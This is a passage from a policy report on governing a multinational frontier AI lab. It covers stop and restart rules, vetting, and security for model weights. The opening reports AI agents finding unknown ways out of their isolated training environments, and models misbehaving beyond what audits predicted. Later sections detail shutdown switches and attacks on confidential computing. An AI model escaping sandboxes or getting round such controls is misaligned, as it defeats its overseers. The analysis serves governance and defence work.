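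The companies' record on restarts is less reassuring. OpenAI and Anthropic each judged their own repairs. OpenAI's restart on 1 October seems careful, because its agents found previously unknown ways out of their isolated environments and engineers closed them before training resumed. But the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not verified the fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At Anthropic, staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use too long.

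A company can also withdraw its own promise to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how many developers' safety policies set conditions for halting development. Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. In a joint lab, the director and the safety officer should each be able to stop a run, but neither alone should be able to restart one after a serious incident or change the conditions for stopping.

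### The host state's regulator

Someone outside the lab can check its judgement, and ITER shows that a national authority can do this for an international project. French nuclear rules include hold points, stages that a builder cannot pass without the regulator's consent. In February 2021 ITER asked to start assembling the reactor inside its outer vessel. The regulator, ASN, had a year to answer and refused a week before the deadline.

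ASN (2022) explains the refusal. ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutron radiation than the design limits allowed, and it had not finished designing the shielding. Shielding is heavy, so the concrete slab under the reactor might have to carry more than planned. ITER's model of the building left out existing faults, including places where the slab had come away from its earthquake supports, as well as the weight of recent design changes. The misshapen edges of the first two chamber sections also made the planned welding doubtful. ASN asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside help, and a complete new application.

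The hold blocked one irreversible step, welding the first two sections together, but ITER could keep preparing them (Perrier 2022, *Tokamak assembly hold point*). Because nothing had been welded, engineers could still lift the faulty first section out of the pit in 2023 (World Nuclear News, *ITER component removed for repairs*).

Perrier, who headed ITER's safety department, wrote in February 2022 that the hold had not affected the schedule and that ITER expected to provide key answers within months. By the end of 2025 ITER had still not reapplied, according to the regulator's successor, ASNR. Other work continued, and ITER had placed six of the nine sections in the pit by late July 2026. It now plans to weld only when all nine are clamped together, which ITER's *Machine assembly* presents as a better way to control distortion. The hold therefore delayed the reactor much less than its length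 suggests, and less than the repairs did.

A host state could set hold points for AI too, for example before a run above a certain size, before a model gets internet access and before the lab publishes any weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators first require a risk assessment for each frontier run, and later approve runs in advance and halt any that the developer failed to report. But a training run has no single moment like the welding of two sections, since the model's abilities grow gradually and sometimes unexpectedly. An AI regulator would also have to answer in weeks, because a year's wait would use up about a quarter of the chips' useful life.

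The other members also have to trust the host's motives. France pays only an eleventh of ITER's construction cost and would gain nothing obvious by stopping it. In Forethought's project, the United States would have half the chips and a strong interest in what they produced. An American regulator could stop a run that the allies wanted, or allow one that frightened them. It would also have no authority over the data centres abroad.

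### Any single founder

Forethought would give the leaders of all nine founding members access to the shutdown switches, but it doesn't specify how many would have to act together.

If each leader could use the switch alone, the Dutch prime minister could stop the chips after an American president ordered the data centres in the United States to work only for the American government. The president would still have the buildings and disks, but nobody in Washington could read the weights if the founders' encryption held.

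If the switch works by sending a stop signal, however, the American government could cut the line beforehand. The president could then use the American switch to shut down the data centres in the other countries, leaving the United States with the only working half. A better design would require every data centre to receive fresh permission from the founders each day, so that cutting the line would stop the machines. A government with months of physical access to the hardware might still find a way around the check.

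Leaders could also use the switches for reasons unrelated to safety. New Zealand's prime minister, whose country might hold 0.2% of the equity, could halt the most expensive training run in history over a trade dispute.

Another gap in Forethought's voting rules is that the list of major decisions includes neither stopping nor restarting a run, even though the proposal favors a monopoly on AGI partly because it would let the project pause for a few months at a time. Stopping and restarting would then be routine decisions, which the United States can make alone. If an ally switched off a run, the United States could vote to restart it an hour later, and the ally could only switch it off again.

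The council can do more by setting the conditions for a stop in advance and controlling restarts than by deciding every stop itself. A council that meets twice a year is too slow to decide when to stop a run, and it knows mainly what the lab's staff tell it.

### How many keys a stop should need

The founders can require several keyholders to act together to stop a training run. Suppose each of the nine founders holds a key and has a 5% chance in any year of trying to stop a run by mistake or for selfish reasons. Under a one-key rule, the lab avoids a bad stop only if all nine refrain. The probability of that is 0.95⁹, or 63%, so the yearly risk of a bad stop is 37%. Under a two-key rule, the lab also avoids a bad stop if exactly one founder acts, which adds 9 × 0.05 × 0.95⁸, or 30%, and cuts the risk to 7%. The actual risk is lower still, because two founders would have to act at the same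 time.

Requiring more keys to stop a run makes a dangerous one harder to stop. If each founder has a 60% chance of noticing a real danger, the same method gives the chance that enough of them notice.

| Keys needed, out of nine | Bad stop in a year | Real danger stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| Two | 7% | 99.6% |
| Three | 0.8% | 97% |
| Four | 0.06% | 90% |
| Six | About one in a million | 48% |

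Forethought requires a two-thirds majority of founders for major decisions, which is six of nine. If stopping a training run took the same majority, the lab would fail to stop for a real danger more often than not. On these numbers, requiring two or three keys to stop a run is much better than requiring one or six.

The calculation assumes that the founders judge independently, and they probably would not. If all nine relied on the same safety report, they would all be right or all be wrong. A report that caught 60% of real dangers would lead to a stop in 60% of those cases, whether the rule required one key or six. Mistaken reports would cause a bad stop in 5% of years under every rule, so requiring more keys would not reduce bad stops.

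Labs' own audits sometimes miss serious problems. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release checks did not warn it how seriously its models would misbehave in later tests. Nine governments with copies of those audits would have had no warning either. Giving more founders the power to stop a training run helps only if they have separate sources of information, such as their own evaluators with direct access to the model.

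Alliances also weaken independence. If the five founders that share intelligence always acted together, a single mistaken judgement could lead them to turn two or three keys. A six-key rule could not be met without them, because there are only four other founders.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Many safety rules make it easy to stop dangerous work and hard to restart it, because a mistaken pause costs much less than the harm it is meant to prevent. A mistaken two-week pause of 100,000 chips wastes about €58 million. If a dangerous model might do €10 billion of harm, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above about 0.6%, provided the lab can use the pause to find and fix the fault. A single credible warning can raise the estimated chance above that threshold, but lowering it again takes much more work because the lab has to show that the danger has gone.

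The usual way to show this is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Critical industries have long used safety cases, and ASN asked ITER for something similar when it demanded a complete new file. According to ASNR, ITER has struggled to write a convincing safety case for the reactor's whole life and now proposes to do it in stages, using what it learns in each phase to justify the next. A joint lab could also restart in stages, with small runs under strict isolation before the large one, as OpenAI did in August.

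The weakness is that members could use a stop to bargain. Stopping all 400,000 chips of the European lab would waste about €16 million a day, but a member that paid 2% of the budget would bear only about €330,000 of that. If the restart needed every founder's vote, that member could demand a contract, a senior post or a concession on something unrelated. If it needed six of the nine votes, any four founders could do the same. France used similar pressure in 1965, when it withdrew its ministers from the council of the European Economic Community for about six months. It returned after the other members agreed to keep seeking consensus when a country's very important interests were at stake.

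Making a member pay for an unjustified stop would discourage such stops, but it would also discourage governments from acting on an honest but uncertain warning.

### Time limits and triggers fixed in advance

A time limit reduces what a member can gain by stopping a run. Suppose any founder could stop a run alone, but only for 14 days and only once a year. If each of nine founders had a 5% chance of making a bad stop in a given year, the lab would average 0.45 bad stops a year and lose 6.3 days of work, less than 2% of the year. That loss is small enough to make the one-key rule acceptable, though the rule looks reckless when a stop can last indefinitely. Fourteen days would have covered OpenAI's 11-day pause, but not the several weeks that Anthropic needed.

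The run should not restart automatically when a time limit expires, because the danger may still be there. ASN had to answer ITER within a year, but it could refuse. Similarly, independent experts could be required to rule on the lab's safety case by the fourteenth day. If they accepted it, the run would restart unless six founders objected. If they rejected it, the pause would continue, and the lab could submit a new case, which the experts would also have to rule on by a deadline. The founder that stopped the run could then not demand concessions in return for a vote to restart it. But the experts would have a great deal of power, so they too would need evidence from sources besides the director.

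Deciding in advance what will pause a training run avoids some disputes. The lab could agree to pause whenever a model reached the internet without permission, monitoring failed, a test score crossed the council's limit or the run used a set amount of computing. No government would then have to accuse another, and none could ask for anything in return for its vote. Forethought's draft treaty includes a version of this, a "responsible scaling policy" for AI development that must be approved by two thirds of the votes. If unsold shares don't vote, however, the United States could approve that policy alone.

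Triggers cover only the dangers that the founders foresaw, so the founders would still need the power to stop a run for other reasons. The rules should be harder to weaken than to strengthen. A simple majority of members could tighten a trigger with immediate effect, but loosening one could require the votes of two thirds of the founders and take effect only after the current run had ended. Members that wanted a paused run to continue would have to fix the fault, because they could not loosen the trigger during the run.

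## Hiring, secondment and security vetting of staff

A rule for pausing a dangerous training run works only if the engineers obey it, and in a joint lab some of them may be paid by a member government. The founders therefore have to decide who employs the staff, how many posts each country can expect, and who checks that a recruit is not secretly working for someone else.

### Employees, secondees and visitors

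A lab can employ staff directly or take them on secondment, which means they work at the lab but remain employees of the government, company or institute that lent them. ITER's founding agreement, as published by the European Commission, allows both and counts secondees as a contribution in kind, like magnets or cable.

Under the staff regulations of the ITER Organization (2012), a secondee answers to the director and, like other staff, may not take instructions from governments. But the secondee is still paid by an employer chosen by the home country's domestic agency. ITER sends its evaluations of the secondee to the agency, and the employer uses them to set pay. ITER may add a monthly allowance for living costs. A secondee who angered a minister at home would have good reason to worry about their job there, even if the director was pleased with their work.

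ITER hardly uses secondment. Only five of its 1,092 staff at the end of 2025 were secondees, according to the ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). Another 219 people, called project associates, came from institutes in the member countries under separate agreements.

CERN has about 2,700 staff members, but more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its machines. CERN's *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007, updated 2016) forbid employees to accept instructions from outside authorities, but the ban does not cover visitors, who normally still belong to a home institution such as a university. This does little harm at CERN because it publishes its results. If a frontier AI lab copied the rule, visitors could work near its secrets with no duty to refuse a government's orders.

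Petropoulos and colleagues favour making their proposed European lab a joint undertaking, a type of EU research body that companies can also join. The *Statutes of the Joint Undertaking* (2020) for one such body let any member propose secondees, who must act with "complete independence" under the executive director. Under the same rule, a company that joined the AI lab could lend engineers to an organisation it competed with.

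Secondment would help with pay, because a company could lend its best researchers and go on paying their usual salaries. ITER's labour costs in 2025 were €191 million, or about €175,000 per person including tax and social contributions. Juijn and colleagues budgeted about three times as much per person for their lab.

Member governments want their own staff in the lab, and a member whose staff work there openly has less reason to plant a spy. The founders could assign secondees to evaluation, safety research and adapting finished models, and have the lab directly employ everyone who handles the weights or the training code. Members would then see least of the most dangerous work, so they would depend on the lab's permanent inspectors to monitor it.

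### National shares of the posts

Article VII.D of the IAEA's Statute makes efficiency, technical competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring. Subject to that, the director must pay due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting from as many regions as possible.

Governments still track how many posts their nationals hold, and the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) lists professional staff by nationality for the member states. In June 2025, only 108 of the 180 members had a national among the 1,136 regular professional staff. Measured against budget contributions, the agency found that the Far East was 52 people short and North America 31. Sixteen members also have arrangements to supply junior officers and paid for 57 in two years, which gives richer countries another way to place people.

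ITER links posts more closely to members' contributions, and governments choose the candidates. Under the 2012 regulations, the director could normally hire only people nominated by the members' domestic agencies, and a member could ask to be consulted before the director renewed the contract of one of its nationals. Even so, members' shares of the staff do not match their shares of the contributions.

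| Member | Share of construction cost | Share of staff, end of 2025 | Share of staff and project associates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45.5% | 62.6% | 54.1% |
| Russia | 9.1% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| China | 9.1% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Japan | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| United States | 9.1% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| India | 9.1% | 1.7% | 13.0% |

India has only 19 staff but 152 project associates, which is more associates than all the other members combined. Counting only staff would therefore badly underestimate how many Indians work on the reactor. CERN hires mainly from its member states and has no fixed national quotas.

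Member states gain knowledge from a frontier lab through the posts their nationals hold. If a member had a right to 10% of the posts in every team, the lab would have to admit its nationals to the team that handles the model weights even if none of them had passed the security checks. The founders could instead set a loose target for each member's share of posts across the whole lab and exempt the sensitive teams.

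### Klaus Fuchs and the British clearance

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and member of the German Communist Party, fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 he joined Britain's secret atomic research. MI5, the British security service, had a report from the German consul in Bristol that he was a communist. MI5 cleared him after some hesitation, because the report came from the Nazi government and the project badly needed theorists. He was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union when he became a British subject in 1942.

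Fuchs went to the United States with the British mission in December 1943. The US Army, which was responsible for security on the Manhattan Project, accepted Britain's assurance about its scientists and did not investigate him itself. Early in 1944, MI5 officers decided not to tell the Americans about his politics because they thought he would find it harder to contact communists in America than in Britain.

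Klaus Fuchs worked first on separating uranium isotopes and then, from August 1944, on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos. Scientists there discussed problems across the laboratory, so he learned much more than his own calculations required. In June 1945, weeks before the first nuclear test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the bomb.

After the war, Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. MI5 reviewed his case again in 1946 and 1947 and monitored his mail for a time, but found nothing beyond the old reports, and the atomic programme did not want to lose him. In 1949 American codebreakers deciphered wartime Soviet messages that pointed to him, and he confessed in January 1950.

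Britain's check had found the relevant fact, but the Americans never learned of it because Britain gave them its conclusion without the file.

### A. Q. Khan and the Dutch subcontractor

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO in May 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, the British, German and Dutch uranium enrichment company. FDO worked on centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. The Dutch authorities gave Khan a limited clearance, apparently reassured by his years of study in Europe and his Dutch-speaking wife.

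Khan's access soon went beyond his clearance. Within days of hiring him, FDO took him to the enrichment plant at Almelo. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks there translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge. By then he had written to Pakistan's prime minister offering his help, after India tested a nuclear device that May.

Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared an office with Khan, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors, but they did not act. By autumn 1975 the Dutch security service also suspected Khan, and FDO moved him to less sensitive work. Officials chose to watch him instead of arresting him. Ruud Lubbers, economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan continue so that it could follow him.

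Khan left for Pakistan that December and did not return. Veerman lost his job. A Dutch court convicted Khan in 1983 of trying to obtain secrets by letter, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons. Pakistan used what he had taken to enrich uranium for its bomb, and his network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

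West Germany lost one of its best designs because of a Dutch security clearance and a careless Dutch subcontractor. A joint lab would have the same problem with firms that maintain its data centres or supply its software, because each member would depend on the others to vet them.

### Who should do the vetting

| Arrangement | Who investigates | Would it have stopped Fuchs? | Would it have stopped Khan? |
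|---|---|---|---|
| Home-state clearance | The recruit's own government | No, because Britain cleared him | Probably not, if Pakistan had vouched for him |
| Mutual recognition | Each government, to a common standard | Perhaps, if Britain had shared its file | Perhaps, if the standard had covered subcontractors |
| The lab's own service | Investigators employed by the lab | Only with access to British records | Perhaps, if it had acted on Veerman's warning |
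| Access by project | Whoever controls the list for each project | No, because he needed the bomb's design for his work | Probably, if managers had obeyed the list |

Home-state clearance is quick because a person's own government has their police, tax and intelligence records, but no government will report its own agent. If five agents apply to a joint lab and three were sent by the governments that clear them, the checks can catch only the other two. At an 80% detection rate, they would stop an average of 1.6 of the five.

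Under mutual recognition, members accept one another's clearances. EU institutions use a variant for their own staff: a national authority investigates, and the institution then decides whether to grant access. The five English-speaking founders in Forethought's project already share intelligence, but they would have to bring in the other four founders. Countries also develop their clearance systems at different speeds. Japan's law extending clearances to sensitive economic information, including in private companies, took effect only in May 2025.

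A vetting service run by the lab would apply one standard to everyone and could notice changes in behaviour after hiring. But its investigators would have no right to see intelligence files, and governments would be reluctant to hand over information that might expose their sources.

Founders could combine these arrangements for the few posts near the model weights. The home state would supply its evidence as well as its verdict, a second member would review the evidence, and the lab's head of security would decide. Founders might also let any one of them object to a candidate, much as states can refuse individual IAEA inspectors. That power is easy to abuse. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A founder that objects should therefore have to give its reasons to a small panel with a deadline and the power to overrule the objection.

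### Why most people a check flags are innocent

Suppose five of the lab's 1,000 staff are spies, and a vetting check catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 2% of honest people. The check would flag about 24 people, of whom four would be spies and about 20 honest, and it would miss one spy.

When agents are rare, even a small error rate among honest people produces more false alarms than correct ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. If the lab had only one agent, about 25 of every 26 people it flagged would be innocent.

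Real checks may do much worse. The US National Research Council calculated in 2003 that a lie-detector test set to catch eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees would also flag nearly 1,600 honest people. At that rate, the lab would flag about 160 innocent people along with the four agents.

A second check of the 24 suspects would help only if it used different evidence. If it were as accurate as the first, it would flag about three of the four agents among them and probably none of the honest staff. If the lab dismissed only people who failed both checks, nearly two of the five agents would remain on average. It would be safer to move all 24 suspects away from the weights, on full pay, until investigators had finished.

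Repeating the check every year would catch some agents recruited after they joined, but it would also flag more innocent people. If the errors were random each year, about 96 of the 995 honest staff would be wrongly flagged at least once in five years. In practice, the same people tend to be wrongly flagged repeatedly, such as those with relatives in a rival country. If all 20 false alarms in a year fell on 200 employees with such relatives, one in ten of them would be wrongly flagged, and other people with relatives there might not apply.

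### Access by project

Under project-based access, staff see only what their current task requires, regardless of nationality. According to press reports in July 2025, OpenAI had begun limiting information about new models to named teams, whose members had to check that a colleague also had access before discussing the work in shared offices.

Limiting who works directly with the weights makes vetting more manageable. If 60 of the 1,000 staff need to do so, and agents are as common among them as elsewhere, the group would contain 0.3 agents on average. The same check would wrongly flag about one honest person, so the lab could spend months investigating each person flagged. The true risk would be higher, because agents would try to get into that group.

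Project lists fail when managers treat them as a formality, as FDO did when it sent Khan to Almelo. They also cannot stop people from stealing material they need for their own work. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents on the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had copied the text into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The lab therefore needs technical limits on what staff can copy as well as project lists.

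Restricting access slows research, because an idea from one team often solves another team's problem. Founders could restrict access to weights, training code and unpublished methods, and leave most safety research open to all staff.

CERN applied a milder version of the same principle when it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024. Russian scientists employed by institutes elsewhere could stay, because the rule depended on their employer, not their nationality.

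### The cost in talent

A ban on certain nationalities is the simplest rule to enforce, and it has some justification. Governments can put pressure on citizens through relatives at home, and a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. But frontier AI research depends heavily on foreigners. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. All 11 of the prominent recruits Meta announced for its new superintelligence lab in mid-2025 had first degrees from outside the United States, seven of them from China.

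Suppose 300 of the lab's 1,000 staff have ties to a rival country, including four of the five agents. Excluding all 300 would keep out four agents and 296 honest staff, or 74 honest staff for each agent. The check described earlier also stops four agents but flags only five honest staff for each. A poor check that caught only one of the five agents would flag 20 honest staff for that agent, which is still fewer than 74, but it would leave the other four agents in place.

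A ban would also miss spies from trusted countries. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, were both born in New York.

An American or Chinese lab could lose its foreign staff and still recruit from a large pool at home. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China, according to a 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution. A lab run by mid-sized countries has no such pool and may need researchers whom the United States has made unwelcome. Forethought thinks that an international project would recruit better than a purely American one, because foreigners may not want to help one country dominate. It expects even American researchers to accept strict security more willingly in such a project. It also suggests that partner countries could bargain by threatening to ban their citizens from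 working on AI in the United States.

The United States has begun restricting the movement of researchers. A law passed in December 2024 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of its nuclear-weapons laboratories from April 2025, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. In September 2025, NASA shut Chinese citizens with American visas out of its facilities. That month President Trump also imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for one year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The first two rules cover government sites, not private AI labs, but a joint lab on government land could come under similar ones.

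China has tried to keep its AI researchers at home. According to press reports in early 2025, officials advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States, and DeepSeek collected some employees' passports. If China joined a joint lab, it could use such controls to recall its staff or stop them from leaving, so the lab should ensure that people from more than one country can run each essential system.

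The host country's rules matter as much as the lab's own clearance process. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, so the lab's clearance might not be enough to let its staff work together. The host agreement should guarantee visas and site access to everyone the lab has cleared, and require the host to give the panel its reasons before excluding anyone. Otherwise a new government in the host country could remove a member country's researchers while leaving that member's voting rights unchanged.

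## Protecting model weights from the lab's own members

Vetting removes some spies, but a member government that wants the lab's model has other ways to try to get it. It may control the land under the data centre, give orders to the data centre's suppliers and read confidential council papers.

### Why a member is harder to stop than an outsider

An outside state that wants to steal the weights has to break into the lab's network or recruit someone there, but a member state already has vetted staff inside the lab and officials who can legitimately ask how its defences work. If the lab refuses to answer them, the member can fairly complain that it is paying for something it cannot supervise.

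Members can also use their own laws to get the weights. In early 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it access to customers' encrypted online backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option for British customers that February. A company that ran a joint lab's servers could receive a similar order from its home government, along with a ban on telling the lab.

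Allies spy on one another through suppliers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) includes Crypto AG in its collection of attacks. This Swiss company sold cipher machines to dozens of governments, including NATO members, while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that British intelligence had hacked Belgacom, a Belgian telephone company that served the European Union's institutions, while Britain was itself an EU member.

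A member could harm the others by stealing the weights or the training methods. The host could also openly seize the machines.

| Loss | How a member might cause it | Would the others notice? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | An engineer or a supplier copies the file | Perhaps never | Splitting the key, encryption inside the chips, limits on outgoing data |
| Theft of training methods | A secondee remembers what colleagues explained | Almost never | Dividing the knowledge among teams |
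| Open seizure | The host's police or soldiers take over the data centre | At once | Split keys, shutdown switches, machines in other countries |

Methods are the easiest of these to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them. The security experts consulted for the report thought that attackers of every level, from amateurs to top intelligence agencies, could easily get methods from people. A conversation or a glimpse of a screen may be enough. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a government that learned two years of a lab's improvements could match the lab's models with an eighth of the computing it would otherwise need.

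Brass-Gershovich and colleagues favour dividing knowledge among teams, but they expect the strictest versions, which include shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel, to disrupt work more than protecting weights does.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's levels describe how strong an attacker a lab can probably resist.

| Level | Attacker | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Two-step logins, access logs, basic staff training, standard security products |
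| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
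| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage cut off from all outside networks, supervision of everyone who enters, mathematically verified hardware, eight independent layers |

The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about the lower security levels but not about the top ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a lab must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

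Leading labs seem to be well short of SL5. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company met SL3 in September 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls to protect its strongest model from criminal groups and other thieves without a state's resources. Its standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, the attackers a joint lab would have most reason to fear. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended SL4 as a target for a future model able to automate AI research.

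In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first draft of a standard for SL5, the top security level. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In RAND's judgement, SL5 was impossible in 2024. Senior security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, so the labs evidently still have most of the work ahead of them.

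The draft prepares for an attack equal to about 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. If the lab had an annual budget of €10 billion and used CERN's scale for member contributions, the Netherlands would pay roughly that much in two years. A government rich enough to be an important member could therefore probably afford to steal the weights, if it had the skills.

### Why a high level is not enough

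RAND's analysis mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly. It warns that the weights are much harder to protect when the host country's own intelligence services use state power to get them. A joint lab could therefore meet SL5 against every outsider and still be unable to protect its weights from its host government.

A member government's advantage over an outside attacker grows quickly with the number of defences it can bypass. Suppose a lab has eight independent layers of defence, and any attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each one. An outsider's chance of getting through all eight is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If a member government can compel the companies that supply four of the layers, it has to get through only the other four, and its chance is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

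A joint lab can respond by buying each layer from a different country, which is easier for a group of nations than for one. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different manufacturers, in series, on every connection between sites. A joint lab could require that the manufacturers also come from different countries, so that a secret flaw in an American device would leave the German device's encryption intact.

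Reaching SL5, the top security level, may also require help from the agencies that members fear. RAND expects a lab to need support from national security services to reach it, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes an American national effort to reach SL5. That could protect a joint lab in the United States from China while giving American officials detailed knowledge of its defences. Other members would need their own experts on the team that designs the defences, and the right to test those defences.

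### Splitting the key among the founders

Threshold secret sharing splits a key among several holders so that a set number of them must combine their parts to use it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three founders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random number, say 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x. It works modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11.

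| Founder | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 + 3 × 2 = 13, or 2 modulo 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 + 3 × 3 = 16, or 5 modulo 11 | 5 |

Founders 2 and 3 find that the line rises by 3 at each step. Going back two steps from founder 2's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Founders 1 and 2 find a step of 2 − 10 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from 10 gives 7. Founders 1 and 3, whose shares are two steps apart, also get 7.

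One founder alone learns nothing about the key. Founder 1 knows that the key plus the step equals 10, but the key could still be any number from 0 to 10, because each has a step that makes the total 10. Real keys are far longer, so a thief cannot try every possibility.

Forethought's plan would divide the encrypted weights among the founders and require two thirds of them to agree before the weights could be decrypted. With nine founders, each would hold one point on a curve that takes six points to determine, instead of a point on a line. Any six founders could then decrypt the weights, but five would learn nothing from their shares, so any four could block decryption by refusing. The simplest method would be to encrypt the weights once and split only the key, because each share of a two-terabyte file would itself take up two terabytes.

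Under this rule, six allies could unlock the weights without the United States, although Forethought's voting system would not let them approve a release over its objection. The American government would probably refuse these terms. Founders could instead make the key the sum of two numbers, give one to the United States, and split the other among the eight allies so that any five can reconstruct it. The United States could then block any unlocking, and so could any four allies together.

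Under the original rule, the five English-speaking founders would need only one more country to unlock the weights, so American diplomats would have to persuade only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

Splitting the key creates new risks. If four founders lost their shares, nobody could read the stored weights again, so each founder would need a well-protected backup of its share. The computer that creates the key could also keep a copy. To prevent this, each founder can pick a random number and split it among all nine, and the lab can use the sum of the nine numbers as the key. No machine then holds the whole key when it is created.

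Thieves might collect shares slowly, one government at a time. The founders can prevent this from working by regularly adding a random line that starts at zero. If they add 5x in the example, the shares become 4, 1 and 9, and any two still give the key, 7. A thief who had stolen founder 1's old share, 10, and founder 2's new share, 1, would calculate a step of 2 and get the wrong key, 8.

### Protecting weights while the chips use them

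Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are in storage. Chips have to read them to train the model or answer questions, and either can run continuously for months. Once six founders have unlocked the weights, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy them. Chips can compute directly on encrypted numbers, but this is many thousands of times slower, which rules it out for frontier models.

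Confidential computing is the more practical option. The chip maker puts a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the result with that key. The founders' computers check the signature, and if the chip is genuine and the software is on the approved list, they send the chip the key that decrypts the weights. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts any data it sends out. The data centre's operators, who control the surrounding server, should see only encrypted data.

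Confidential computing makes a big difference when the host country's citizens run the building. An engineer with full control of the server cannot simply copy the weights. If the engineer changed the software, its measurement would change too, and the founders would refuse to send the key that decrypts the weights. Members can also approve programs in advance. If they approve only programs for training and answering questions, nobody can run one that exports the weights. However, Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips cannot prevent someone from combining several approved operations to leak data.

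The members also have to trust the chip maker, which knows how its chips identify themselves and could certify a fake one. Anyone who alters a chip in the factory can build in a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Nvidia, an American company, designs most advanced AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them, so the other members would have to trust that the American government had not secretly compelled Nvidia to help it. Members could inspect a random sample of chips from each delivery, but they might miss a well-hidden alteration. Using chips from two designers would help less than using two encryption devices, because a thief who broke either design could read whatever weights its chips held.

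Physical access remains the main weakness. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on a protected area in the server's main processor, and commercial makers do not promise protection against people who can handle the hardware, according to Thiergart and colleagues. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read signals between the processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that servers use to prove they are genuine, and showed that this undermined the protection on Nvidia's chips too. A host government would have much better equipment and as much time as it wanted.

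Founders can make the weights harder to steal by giving each chip a separate key for its part of the model. A two-terabyte model would fill about 11 chips with 190 gigabytes of memory each, so a thief would have to break into all 11. If the chips shared a key, breaking into one would be enough. Chips could also erase their keys when they detected tampering. Guards from several countries could watch the machines together, and the founders could put seals and cameras on the server cabinets, as the IAEA does with nuclear material.

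These measures cannot stop a host government that is willing to act openly. During Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. RAND notes that a military takeover usually provokes retaliation, but a government that seizes a building on its own territory faces less of it than an invader would. Confidential computing still helps, because the host would have to seize the chips openly instead of copying the weights in secret. The other founders could then stop sending keys, and the host might have to attack the chips before they lost power or erased their memory. But if the keys were valid for months, the host could keep using the model until they expired.

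### Limiting how much data can leave

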